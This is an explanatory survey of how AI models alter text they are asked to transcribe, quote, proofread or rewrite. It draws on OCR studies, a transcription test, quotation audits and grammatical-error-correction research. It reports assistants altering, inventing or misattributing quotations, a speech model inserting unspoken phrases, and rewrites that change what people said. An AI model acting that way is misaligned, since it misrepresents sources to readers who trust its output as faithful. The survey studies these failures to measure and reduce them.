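| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (general) | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
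| Qwen3.5-4B (general) | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (OCR specialist) | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |

Even olmOCR, which had the highest share of restorations among its errors, copied about 95% of the scrambled words correctly. These models do restore words, but much less often than a reader might assume from the headline percentages.

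The last column is more worrying, because Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on untouched words when other words on the page were scrambled. This was the largest rise among the general-purpose models, and the figures for olmOCR imply a ninefold rise. An average English page had about 600 words, of which 44 were scrambled. At these rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about 16 errors on the untouched words and fewer than two on the scrambled ones. The counts include missing words, so skipped lines may account for some of the errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that restorations and errors on untouched words have a common cause, because systems prone to one tended to be prone to the other.

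The scores also miss some changes, because the researchers removed special characters and collapsed the spacing before comparing texts. A model that lost every paragraph break would not be marked down for it.

### Does a stronger language prior cause more rewriting?

A language prior is what a model has learned from its training text about which words are likely. Lee and colleagues argue that stronger priors cause more rewriting. As evidence, they note that traditional programs were the most faithful of the three groups, followed by specialised OCR models and then general-purpose models.

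Two of the paper's results fit this explanation badly. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model, so it should have a strong prior, yet it restored no scrambled words and was about as robust as the traditional programs. Specialist training should have weakened olmOCR's prior, yet restorations made up a larger share of its errors than of any other system's. The ranking of the groups is also less consistent outside English. On the altered Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate fell slightly while Tesseract's rose.

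Comparing models of different sizes doesn't strengthen the argument. Larger models should have stronger priors, but extra errors didn't rise steadily with size. In both Qwen families, the version with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had fewer extra errors than the four-billion version, but versions with around 30 billion were no worse than the four-billion ones. The claim is hard to test on these data because the researchers inferred the strength of a prior from a system's category instead of measuring it.

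More plausibly, rewriting depends on how strong the prior is relative to the evidence from the image. A model that reads letters very well can have a strong prior but seldom rely on it, which would explain Gemini-3-Flash's behaviour. olmOCR may favour the likely word because training on clean documents gives a model few examples where that word is wrong, but this is a guess.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model gives each token with and without the page image. When olmOCR wrongly printed one real Greek word for another, the image contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings, so these errors probably came in large part from the model's prior. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to such errors, so two models can make the same kind of mistake for different reasons.

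Lee and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers. They highlighted one word on each page, asked the model to read it, and used cosine similarity to compare the model's internal numbers for the altered and original pages. The numbers were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. By the last layer, the similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random strings. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the lookalikes and none of the random strings, which resemble no particular word.

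In some early and late layers, the model gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the same word unaltered, so it had not simply skipped over the odd spellings. Attention here is the weight that a part of the image carries in the calculation. The restored words differed from the other scrambled words in their similarity in the last layer. Of the 20 restorations, 19 were in the quarter of scrambled words with the highest similarity, and they made up nearly one in five of the words in that quarter.

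Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites a word when its internal representation barely changes. However, the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so a model about to answer "problem" for both pages will have similar numbers there. The similarity may therefore be a sign of the coming answer and not its cause. Short words do seem more at risk, but twenty cases are too few to support the sharp cut-off the researchers report, with restorations common in words of four to six letters and absent in words of eight or more.

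Warning two small Qwen models that a page might contain typos and telling them to transcribe it exactly reduced the extra errors on scrambled pages by 48% in one model and 30% in the other. On clean pages, though, the error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66% in the first and from 0.25% to 0.34% in the second. The warning is worthwhile for a page full of odd spellings, but it could make the transcription of an ordinary page slightly worse.

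### One long report, nine tools

Most real documents contain ordinary slips, not scrambled words. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a test on one such document, the 317-page final report of a Canadian inquiry into a mass shooting. DAISY works on accessible formats, such as braille and audio, for people who cannot use standard print. Its testers matched paragraphs of at least 100 characters, left out tables, compared the texts word by word, and checked the differences against the printed page. They compared about 70,000 words per conversion. The two million words in the title appear to come from about 30 conversions of the same text.

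The testers had planned to use the text stored inside the PDF as their reference. Gemini Flash 3.5's output differed from it in 3.34% of words, but most of the errors were in the stored text, which had "COvID" for "COVID" and hyphens left over from line breaks. A screen reader would have read those errors aloud to a blind user, although the page looked correct.

| Tool | Runs | Errors after checking | Examples |
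|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (traditional OCR) | 1 per language setting | 7 with English only, 1 with French added | Utøya → Utoya |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 1 | 4 | theme → them, Mae → Mac |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, verbatim prompt | 5 | 0 to 2 per run | came → come |
| Marker | 7 | 7 in every run, plus misreadings in some | denturist → dentist |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | 8 to 12 per run | disserved → dissolved |
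| Mistral OCR | 5 | One place name wrong 3 to 5 times per run, plus smaller changes | Portapique → Portuguese |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | About 260 changed quotation marks per run, plus up to 3 paraphrases | reading → hearing |

The other two tools, Acrobat and MuPDF, extracted the stored text with its faults.

Four errors in 70,000 words is a rate of 0.006%, which is very good for most purposes. But a model can only normalise unusual passages, and the report had few. Judging by the tools' corrections, the report contained at least four grammatical slips, such as "enable theme to provide" and "would came back to visit". Gemini corrected two of them with its original prompt. An error rate over all words can therefore be tiny even if a model alters a large share of the words that a historian or lawyer would want left alone.

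The worst errors in the test were in text that read fluently. Marker changed "denturist", a person who makes and fits dentures, to "dentist", and nobody reading the converted report would suspect the change. It made this error in all seven runs, including the run in its most accurate mode, so repeating the conversion would not have exposed it. Equalify Reflow's paraphrases changed from run to run, and one run moved an event from Highway 4 to Highway 2.

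The verbatim prompt told Gemini to copy character for character, leave obvious mistakes alone, and put fidelity above readability. It still allowed the model to rejoin words split at the end of a line. The number of errors fell, but the comparison is between five runs and what seems to be a single run of the original prompt. DAISY says that no names or places changed in the five runs, yet its own list includes two respelled Mi'kmaq proper nouns, which an archive of Indigenous history would count as serious errors.

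### Old books and manuscripts

Older texts give a model many more chances to normalise, because their spelling can depart from the modern standard in every line. Such changes would be errors in a diplomatic transcription, which keeps the original spelling, but sometimes the task is to modernise it. In *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models*, Domingo and Casacuberta (2025) conclude that statistical machine translation, an older technique, still suits that task better than the two methods they built on language models.

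Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On real scans, neither type was clearly more accurate. Kraken, a traditional program trained on similar books, had the lowest character error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek. Tesseract, the other traditional program, did worse than most of the models in Greek and all of them in Arabic.

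The difference appeared when Karamolegkou and colleagues rendered text with its characters rearranged or replaced. In Greek, this raised the character error rate by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 for the traditional programs. In Arabic, the increases were 11 to 26 points and 3 to 6 points, respectively. Changing the order of whole words had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spellings caused more difficulty than nonsensical sentences. The researchers leave the cause open, because the error rate would rise whether the models repaired the text towards likely words or were simply worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters.

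Correction by a second model can make a transcript better or worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave the transcripts to a language model for correction without showing it the page. The corrections improved the transcripts from four of the seven Greek systems but made those from six of the seven Arabic systems worse.

Models sometimes normalise old texts towards archaic spelling instead of modern spelling. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, found that Gemini and Qwen models inserted archaic letters from the wrong period into transcripts of 18th-century Russian print. The models apparently produced what old Russian text usually looks like instead of what was on the page. This problem should be worse with handwriting, because models have to rely more on their prior expectations when letters are unclear.

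### Speech

Professional transcribers distinguish full verbatim, which keeps every "um", repetition and false start, from clean verbatim, which drops them. Speech recognition systems usually produce something close to clean verbatim, whether or not the user has chosen it, and the standard scoring method doesn't show this. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's speech model, Radford and colleagues normalised both the reference transcript and the system's output before calculating the word error rate. They removed fillers such as "uh" and "um", expanded contractions, and changed British spellings to American ones, so a system that made these changes itself would score as well as one that didn't.

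Removing hesitations from a transcript makes sense when comparing how well systems recognise words, and few people want them in the minutes of a meeting. But a lawyer may care that a witness paused before answering, and a speech therapist needs the repetitions. Pauses can also cause errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recorded interviews and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder, and with recordings that had longer silences. OpenAI has released newer speech models since, so the rate may have changed.

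### Copying text that is already in the prompt

A model given plain text in its prompt cannot misread a letter shape or mishear a word, so its copying should be close to perfect. Most research on copying has asked whether models can do it at all. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, copied text from the prompt far better than state space models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. So a transformer that changes a word in a short passage probably could have copied it correctly.

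In Equalify Reflow, another program first extracts the text, and Claude then edits each page against its image. Claude replaced "wide-ranging" with "far-ranging" even though it had the extracted text to work from. The task was looser than pure copying, since the tool aims for clean, readable pages. When a document needs only a change of layout, it is safer to have the model mark where the headings and paragraphs go and let ordinary software move the original characters.

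### Quotations in AI assistants

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be someone's actual words. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is the largest check on whether AI assistants meet that expectation. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers that free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025.

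Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. These figures include altered wording, invented quotations and correct words credited to the wrong person, so the rate for alteration alone must be lower. The assistants also had to find a source before they could quote it, so they could fail in more ways than a model copying a passage from its prompt.

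Nieman Lab reported in February 2025 that an earlier BBC study had found that 13% of the quotations sourced from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. That study counted quotations and the later one (2025) counted answers, so their similar figures do not show that the rate stayed the same. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the later study's overall results in July 2026. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer chatbots in February 2026, but with factual questions. The quotation figures therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced.

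Several of the altered quotations look like normalisation. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, a union leader told the BBC that the workers could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". It kept the sum and much the same complaint, but made her angry words sound formal. Gemini similarly altered a quotation from a satirical programme on Radio France, printing "ce n'est pas" where the transcript had "c'était pas". This changed the tense and restored the "ne" that French speakers often drop.

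Another change altered a claim without reversing it. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation". In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity's version was that the criteria "remain unmet", which turned a refusal to negotiate the criteria into a finding that the country had not met them.

### When an altered quotation changes the meaning

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the United States Supreme Court considered how much a writer can alter a quotation. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm, saying that she had invented quotations that made him look vain and dishonest. As a public figure, he had to show that she published something false knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court had to decide whether deliberately changing a speaker's words met this standard.

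The Court ruled that altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Masson had proposed a stricter rule, under which any change beyond correcting grammar or syntax would prove falsity. The Court rejected it, partly because journalists working from notes often have to reconstruct what people said. It also rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which protected an altered quotation if it was a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said, because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation of them.

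The Court treated two of the disputed passages differently. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he changed his middle name because it "sounded better", but on tape he said he "just liked" it. The Court found no material difference. Malcolm also quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", but on tape he said only that senior analysts thought him too junior to be seen with. The Court held that a jury could find this difference material, because describing how others see your rank is less damaging than calling yourself an intellectual gigolo. A jury eventually found in Malcolm's favour.

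The Court counted the manner of expression as part of the meaning. This matters for the Birmingham quotation, because a comparison of factual claims would probably miss the loss of "savage". That change would be hard to call defamatory, since it makes the speaker sound milder. The "remain unmet" quotation is a much clearer case of a material change. But the Court was deciding when a writer can be liable for damaging someone's reputation, and a newspaper or court reporter needs a higher standard than avoiding liability. A model asked to quote makes an error even if it only replaces "just liked" with "sounded better".

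### How to check a copy

A program should check each quotation by searching the source for the exact string. It can ignore line breaks and the difference between straight and curly quotation marks, but it should not ignore capitals, other punctuation or small words. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program should search for each part separately and confirm that the parts occur in the right order. A person should check anything in square brackets. When the search fails, an editor can restore the original words or remove the quotation marks and paraphrase.

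An exact match doesn't show who was speaking. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark that a Ukrainian minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had made about a minerals deal, and a string search would not have caught the error. Someone still has to read the sentences around the quotation. A developer can prevent altered wording by having the model point to the passage and letting software copy it into the answer.

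Transcription needs a test with planted errors, because a clean page cannot show whether a model would have corrected a slip.

1. Choose typical pages whose transcripts someone has checked against the originals, and keep a clean version of each.
2. In a second version, plant the kinds of oddity that the real documents contain, such as a wrong but real word ("theme" for "them"), an obsolete spelling, a rare name or an unexpected number. Random strings are too easy, since Qwen3-VL-4B never restored one to the original word.
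3. Run both versions several times with the prompt intended for the real work.
4. Record whether the model kept each planted oddity, restored the usual form or made some other error, and count the errors on untouched words in both versions.
5. Score the transcripts with punctuation and capitals left in.

To rule out a restoration rate above 1%, a model must copy about 300 planted oddities without restoring any of them to the usual form, as with a sample of rewrites. To test speech transcription, a volunteer can record a script that includes hesitations, false starts and phrases like "we was".

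Finished transcripts also need checking, even when no reliable reference exists. One way is to run a second tool over the same pages and check the original wherever the two transcripts differ. The second tool should be a traditional OCR program, because two language models can produce the same wrong word. In DAISY's test, all the tools built on language models changed "theme" to "them" at least once, while ABBYY FineReader kept "theme".

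## Correcting errors without rewriting

Correcting a text, unlike copying it, requires a model to decide what counts as an error. Researchers call this task grammatical error correction, although it also covers spelling, punctuation and word choice. They use either a minimal-edit standard, which allows only changes that remove errors, or a fluency-edit standard, which also allows rephrasing correct but awkward wording until the text sounds like a native speaker's.

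*ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example sentence from a learner's essay. The table splits the sentence into four parts and compares a human annotator's near-minimal correction with ChatGPT's freer one.

| Learner | Annotator | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| For an example, if exercising is | For example, if exercising is | For example, if exercise is |
| helpful for family potential disease, | helpful for a potential family disease, | helpful in preventing potential family diseases, |
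| we can always look for more chances | we can always look for more chances | we can always look for more opportunities |
| for the family to go exercise. | for the family to do exercise. | for the family to exercise. |

ChatGPT's sentence reads better, but "chances" was already correct, and "preventing" is more specific than what the learner wrote, since exercise can also help people who are already ill. The annotator's version is still clumsy, but it leaves the learner to decide the meaning.

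### How the F0.5 score works

To score a corrector, researchers compare its edits with a reference, which is a version of the text that a person has corrected. An edit that matches the reference counts as right, and any other edit counts as needless or wrong. Three formulas turn these counts into a score:

precision = matching edits ÷ all edits the system made

recall = matching edits ÷ all edits in the reference

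F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The 0.5 in the name means that recall has half the importance of precision. In terms of individual edits, the difference is larger, as the same formula written in counts shows:

F0.5 = (1.25 × matches) ÷ (1.25 × matches + needless edits + 0.25 × missed errors)

The standard tests of grammatical error correction count each needless edit as heavily as four missed errors. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, explain that these tests use learners' writing, where a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed error. The same weighting suits most proofreading, because a bad edit adds a fault that the writer may not notice, while a missed error leaves the text no worse than it was.

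Suppose a text contains ten errors. One system fixes all ten but makes six needless changes, while a more cautious system fixes six errors and makes one needless change.

| System | Fixed | Missed | Needless | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 0 | 6 | 62.5% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 1 | 85.7% | 60% | 78.9% |

If precision and recall counted equally, the thorough system would score higher, 77% to 71%. Like word error rate, both versions of the score do not measure how much harm an edit does.

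### Overcorrection from 2023 to 2026

Researchers noticed overcorrection within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014, a standard set of essays by non-native speakers. They compared it with Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, and GECToR, a research system that labels each word with an edit instead of rewriting the sentence. ChatGPT had the highest recall (63%) and the lowest precision (51%), while GECToR had 38% recall and 71% precision. In a sample of 20 sentences, two annotators counted 30 overcorrections by ChatGPT, one by Grammarly and none by GECToR. But ChatGPT overlooked only three errors, while Grammarly overlooked 14 and GECToR 13.

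A month later, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, found the same pattern in English, German and Chinese. On BEA-2019, a larger English test set that covers a wider range of ability, ChatGPT's precision was 32% to 35%, even though the prompt asked it to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. T5, a model trained for the task, reached 73% with similar recall. On JFLEG, a test set whose references are fluency edits, the same kind of editing helped ChatGPT slightly outscore the same T5 model.

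Much stronger models still overcorrect. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, simply asked seven models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model of early 2026, had a precision of about 53% on BEA-2019, so nearly half of its edits did not match the reference. These tests use separate sentences, but the grammar-only edits that Abdulhai and colleagues collected show that models also overcorrect whole essays.

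Whether overcorrection grows with model size is less clear. *Encode Errors* (2026) reports that larger models tend to correct too much, which raises recall and lowers precision. But in Karpo and Chernodub's tests, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash changed slightly more words per sentence than Gemini 3.1 Pro did under the same prompt.

### Fine-tuning for minimal edits

Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 2 models, training them further on learners' sentences paired with corrections. In the last stage, they trained first on sentences with errors and then, more gently, on sentences that needed no correction, so that the models learned to leave acceptable sentences alone. Developers of earlier systems often removed such sentences from the training data because those systems corrected too little.

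Strengthening that last step makes the model more cautious. On development data, which researchers use to choose settings, the gentlest version found 58% of the errors with 65% precision, while the strongest found only 32% with 79% precision. An intermediate setting had the best F0.5, finding 50% of the errors with 74% precision. It missed about seven more errors in every hundred than ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets.

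The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 78.7 on the BEA-2019 test set, a record for a single model at the time. It missed 33% of the reference edits there and 52% on CoNLL-2014. To use the method, people need suitable hardware and a model they can retrain, and they have to search for the right setting separately for each model and dataset.

### Keeping only the edits that recur

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) filter a model's output without changing the model. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness, and a program lists the edits in each version. The program then applies to the original sentence only the edits that appear in at least a set number of versions. The idea is that a real error usually has few possible fixes, while a stylistic change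 can take many forms, so it seldom recurs.

In one example, a learner wrote "when the semester start". A single output from Llama 3.1 fixed the verb, but it also contracted "can not", changed "travelling" to the American "traveling", and ran on into unrelated text. Keeping only the edits that occurred in seven of the eight versions left just the correction to "starts".

Goto and colleagues tested the voting method on nine datasets in seven languages. On BEA-2019, it raised the F0.5 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 56.3 to 68.7, but the share of errors the model missed also rose, from 37% to 46%. The largest gain was on CWEB-G, which contains website text with few errors. Llama's score there rose from 22.9 to 36.9, and the share of errors it missed rose from 39% to 67%. Voting did less well on texts that needed many corrections, and it lowered Qwen's score on German learners' writing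 from 55.5 to 48.7.

Agreement between versions is also weak evidence that an edit is right, because a model that consistently changes a spelling to "traveling" will do so in every version, whether or not it corrects an error. On CWEB-G, the researchers kept only edits that all eight versions shared, but 58% to 62% of those edits did not match the references, depending on the model.

### Listing the edits a model may make

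Karpo and Chernodub tried to get the same restraint from the prompt alone, adding to it in stages. A rule to make the smallest possible edits and never paraphrase raised F0.5 by 1 to 11 points for six of the seven models on development data. It also cut recall by 6 to 22 points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found 31% of the errors, down from 51%. Adding eight sample corrections recovered some of that loss for most models.

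They then added a list of 25 permitted kinds of edit, such as fixing a wrong preposition or a missing comma. When the prompt already included the samples, the list helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finally, they had Claude revise the prompts one rule at a time and kept only revisions that raised the score. The resulting prompt for Gemini replaced the technical list with a plain description of what to fix and what to leave alone, and an instruction to leave the original unchanged when in doubt. Clear limits on what to change may therefore matter more than a complete classification of errors.

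Batching several sentences into one request also made most models more cautious. With 15 sentences per request instead of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision rose from 59% to 63% and its recall fell from 52% to 45%, which raised its F0.5 by less than one point. Very large batches can produce much worse results. Qwen3-8B found only 11% of the errors in batches of 120. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, so that only obvious errors stand out, but they did not test this. Their batches contained unrelated sentences, so the effect may differ in continuous prose.

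The next table compares the three remedies on the BEA-2019 test set. The first two rows come from Goto and colleagues, the third from Staruch and colleagues, and the rest from Karpo and Chernodub. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the scores and gains that Karpo and Chernodub report.

| Method | Model | Precision | Errors missed | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with four examples | Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 36% | 59.5 |
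| Voting among eight versions | Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 40% | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 31% | 77.4 |
| Plain request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 53% | about 26% | about 56.5 |
| Listed edits, examples and batches of 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 32% | 72.9 |
| Revised prompt in batches of 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | about 34% | 78.3 |

Fine-tuning did better than voting on the same model and missed no more errors than the ordinary prompt. Part of its advantage must come from training on sentences from the same collection as the test. The revised prompts also benefited from that collection, and on CoNLL-2014 Gemini scored only 67.1 with its revised prompt. For someone using a commercial chatbot, revising the prompt is the most practical of the three methods, but it still left about a third of the errors uncorrected.

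### Do the references penalise good edits?

All these scores count an edit as bad if it is missing from the reference. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016), in *There's No Comparison*, objected to this because a sentence often has several good corrections and the reference contains only one or a few. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) gives an example where strict matching accepts one of a system's four edits and marks the other three wrong.

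The semester example has the same problem. Its reference also changes "get away from" to "get over", so the voting method lost credit for leaving a grammatical phrase alone.

Some reference corrections are wrong. Staruch and colleagues discovered this by accident when they asked a Llama model to tidy only the spacing in the corrected sentences of three datasets. The model overcorrected, altering the text of 6% to 8% of the sentences. In samples of these alterations, they judged that 72% to 81% fixed real errors the annotators had missed, while 10% to 13% failed to fix an error or added one. They estimate that at least 5% of the references are faulty.

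In Fang and colleagues' results, ChatGPT's best F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 was 53.2 with the official references. Scored against ten people's corrections, it rose to 71.7, close to the 72.6 that those people averaged when scored against one another. T5's score also rose, from 66.8 to 81.2, so the gap between the two systems shrank only from 13.6 points to 9.5. Narrow references therefore explain some, but not most, of why ChatGPT scored lower than T5. T5 also scored well above the human annotators, which suggests that a very high F0.5 can come from correcting more cautiously than people do.

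Direct judgements of the edits favour the models more strongly. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) examines 1,730 cases in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o departed from the reference. The model's version was better in 36% and equally valid in 38%. Two model judges decided most cases, and people settled the rest, where the judges disagreed. This GPT-4o had been trained in correction, so an ordinary chatbot's departures might be worse. In a much smaller comparison, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports that people preferred a rewrite to a more restrained correction 83% of the time, apparently in 10 of 12 pairs.

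A correction may improve a sentence and still change more than was requested. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024) points out that human raters may prefer fluent corrections that don't help learners. Annotation guidelines call for minimal edits so that learners see how to repair what they were trying to say rather than how to avoid it.

The reply also holds outside the classroom, because raters who choose the better sentence are judging its quality, not its faithfulness to the original. The ratings show that F0.5 overstates how many of a model's edits are mistakes, but not that a writer who asked for a proofread would want "chances" changed to "opportunities".

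### Getting a proofread and nothing more

A good request states what to fix, what to leave alone and what to do in case of doubt. For example:

> Proofread this text. Fix only clear mistakes in spelling, grammar and punctuation, with the smallest change that works. Use British spelling. Keep my wording, sentence order and tone, even where you could improve them. Do not alter names, figures or quotations. If you are not sure that something is a mistake, leave it and put a question at the end. Return correct sentences exactly as they are.

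Someone writing in dialect should say so, or the model may treat "we was" as a mistake. Two or three sample corrections can also help, especially if one shows a plain but correct sentence left unchanged.

The writer can then review the result edit by edit:

1. Keep the original in a separate file, and send the model about a page at a time.
2. Use a word processor's "compare documents" function to show every difference. The model's own list of changes may be incomplete.
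3. Look first at edits to numbers, names, negatives and small words such as "might".
4. For each remaining edit, name the mistake it fixes. If the original was already correct, reject the edit, even if the new version sounds better.
5. Read the corrected text once more for errors the model missed. An ordinary spelling checker will catch some of them.

Repeating the request in a new conversation is worthwhile for an important text. An edit that appears in only one of the two results is more suspect, but one that appears in both may still be unnecessary.

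Several signs show that the model has gone beyond proofreading:

- It has replaced correct words with synonyms.
- It has switched between British and American spelling, or expanded contractions.
- It has merged, split or reordered sentences that were already grammatical.
- It has added a reason, an example or a linking phrase.
- It has changed nearly every sentence. Even in BEA-2019's development set, about a third of the sentences needed no correction, and a practised writer's text should have many more.

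If most of the edits are of these kinds, copying the few real corrections into the original by hand is safer than asking the model to undo the extra changes, because the model could alter the text again.

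## Rewriting personal and dialect writing: what happens to the author's voice

Someone who asks a model to improve a personal story allows far more changes than someone who asks it to proofread, so counting needless edits is not very informative. Researchers instead look for changes that recur across many authors. If a model uses longer words and adds commas in almost every author's story, that style probably comes from the model.

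### What models do to personal stories

The fullest evidence comes from van Nuenen's study of 300 stories, which average 244 words and include transcribed oral history, Reddit posts and written recollections. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, once for each of the "improve", "preserve voice" and "rewrite" requests, producing 2,700 rewrites.

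When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 stylistic markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and function words by 8%. Commas rose by 67%, from about 8 to 13 per story. Dashes rose by 326% from a low base, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Words became longer and the vocabulary more varied. Asking the models to "rewrite" the stories had nearly the same effect as asking them to "improve" them, so the changes don't depend on a request for better prose.

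The models used emotion words 14% more often than the original writers did, but in calmer sentences. One writer described a break-up in a long, breathless run of clauses ending with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 split the run into orderly sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying". The meaning is the same, but the writer sounds more composed.

Van Nuenen also counted five features of how narrators present events. Clauses about doing or perceiving something became rarer, as did words such as "because" and "therefore". Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and abstract nouns, such as "realization", became more common. These effects were mostly smaller than those on vocabulary and punctuation, but they come closer to changing the content. After a "because" is removed, a story may no longer explain why somebody acted, and adding "looking back" implies a reflection the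 narrator may never have had.

Some of the quoted rewrites clearly change what the person said. A health insurance executive advised listeners to "try to go toward" work that offers a broad perspective, and added that he "wouldn't just shut yourself off" to opportunities. In Gemini's version he says "I always advise" seeking such work and "I urge you never to close yourself off". Van Nuenen presents this as an example of inflated vocabulary, but the rewrite also makes the advice firmer and has the man say he always gives it, which he had not claimed.

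The models differed more in how much they changed than in what they changed. In the next table, the average effect is the mean absolute Cohen's d over the 13 markers. The last two columns are for the "improve" prompt.

| Model | Average effect, "improve" | Average effect, "rewrite" | Average effect, "preserve voice" | Rewrites matched to their source | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
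| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 14.3% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.0% | 5% |

The study has no human baseline, but comparing the models partly makes up for this. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4's average effect was less than half of Gemini's, so the instruction did not require changes as large as Gemini's.

GPT-5.4 kept more of the authors' habits on the 13 markers than the other two models did, but it was the least faithful on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Van Nuenen calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. All three models made the stories more predictable, and GPT-5.4 did so the most.

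GPT-5.4 and Gemini also merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude added nine. Claude's sentences became longer on average too, so it must have added a good deal of text.

To see whether any of the original style survived, van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source using only average word length and statistics about short sequences of letters. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time, and the success rate for rewrites by Claude and Gemini was close to that. A reader could still match the stories by their events. The test is also so coarse that it might fail after a light human edit, so the result doesn't show that the writers had become unidentifiable.

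Van Nuenen suggests that the models pull every text towards the same level of formality, making informal texts more formal and formal texts less so. The evidence is that GPT-5.4 removed contractions from oral histories but added some to the more formal recollections. For the Reddit posts, which had the most contractions to begin with, the main text reports a fall but the supplementary figures show a rise. Of the two shifts, only the one towards formality is well supported.

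### What a voice-preserving prompt protects

A short instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. This reduction is worthwhile, but 0.76 is still close to the usual threshold for a large effect. The reduction was also uneven.

| Feature | Change under "improve" | With the request to preserve voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | Almost no average change |
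| Emotion words | +14% | Effect about 55% smaller |
| Word length | +8.5% | Effect about 55% smaller |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +35% |
| Share of the text taken up by very common words | −11.5% | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | Effect only 10–15% smaller |
| Function words | −8% | Effect only 10–15% smaller |

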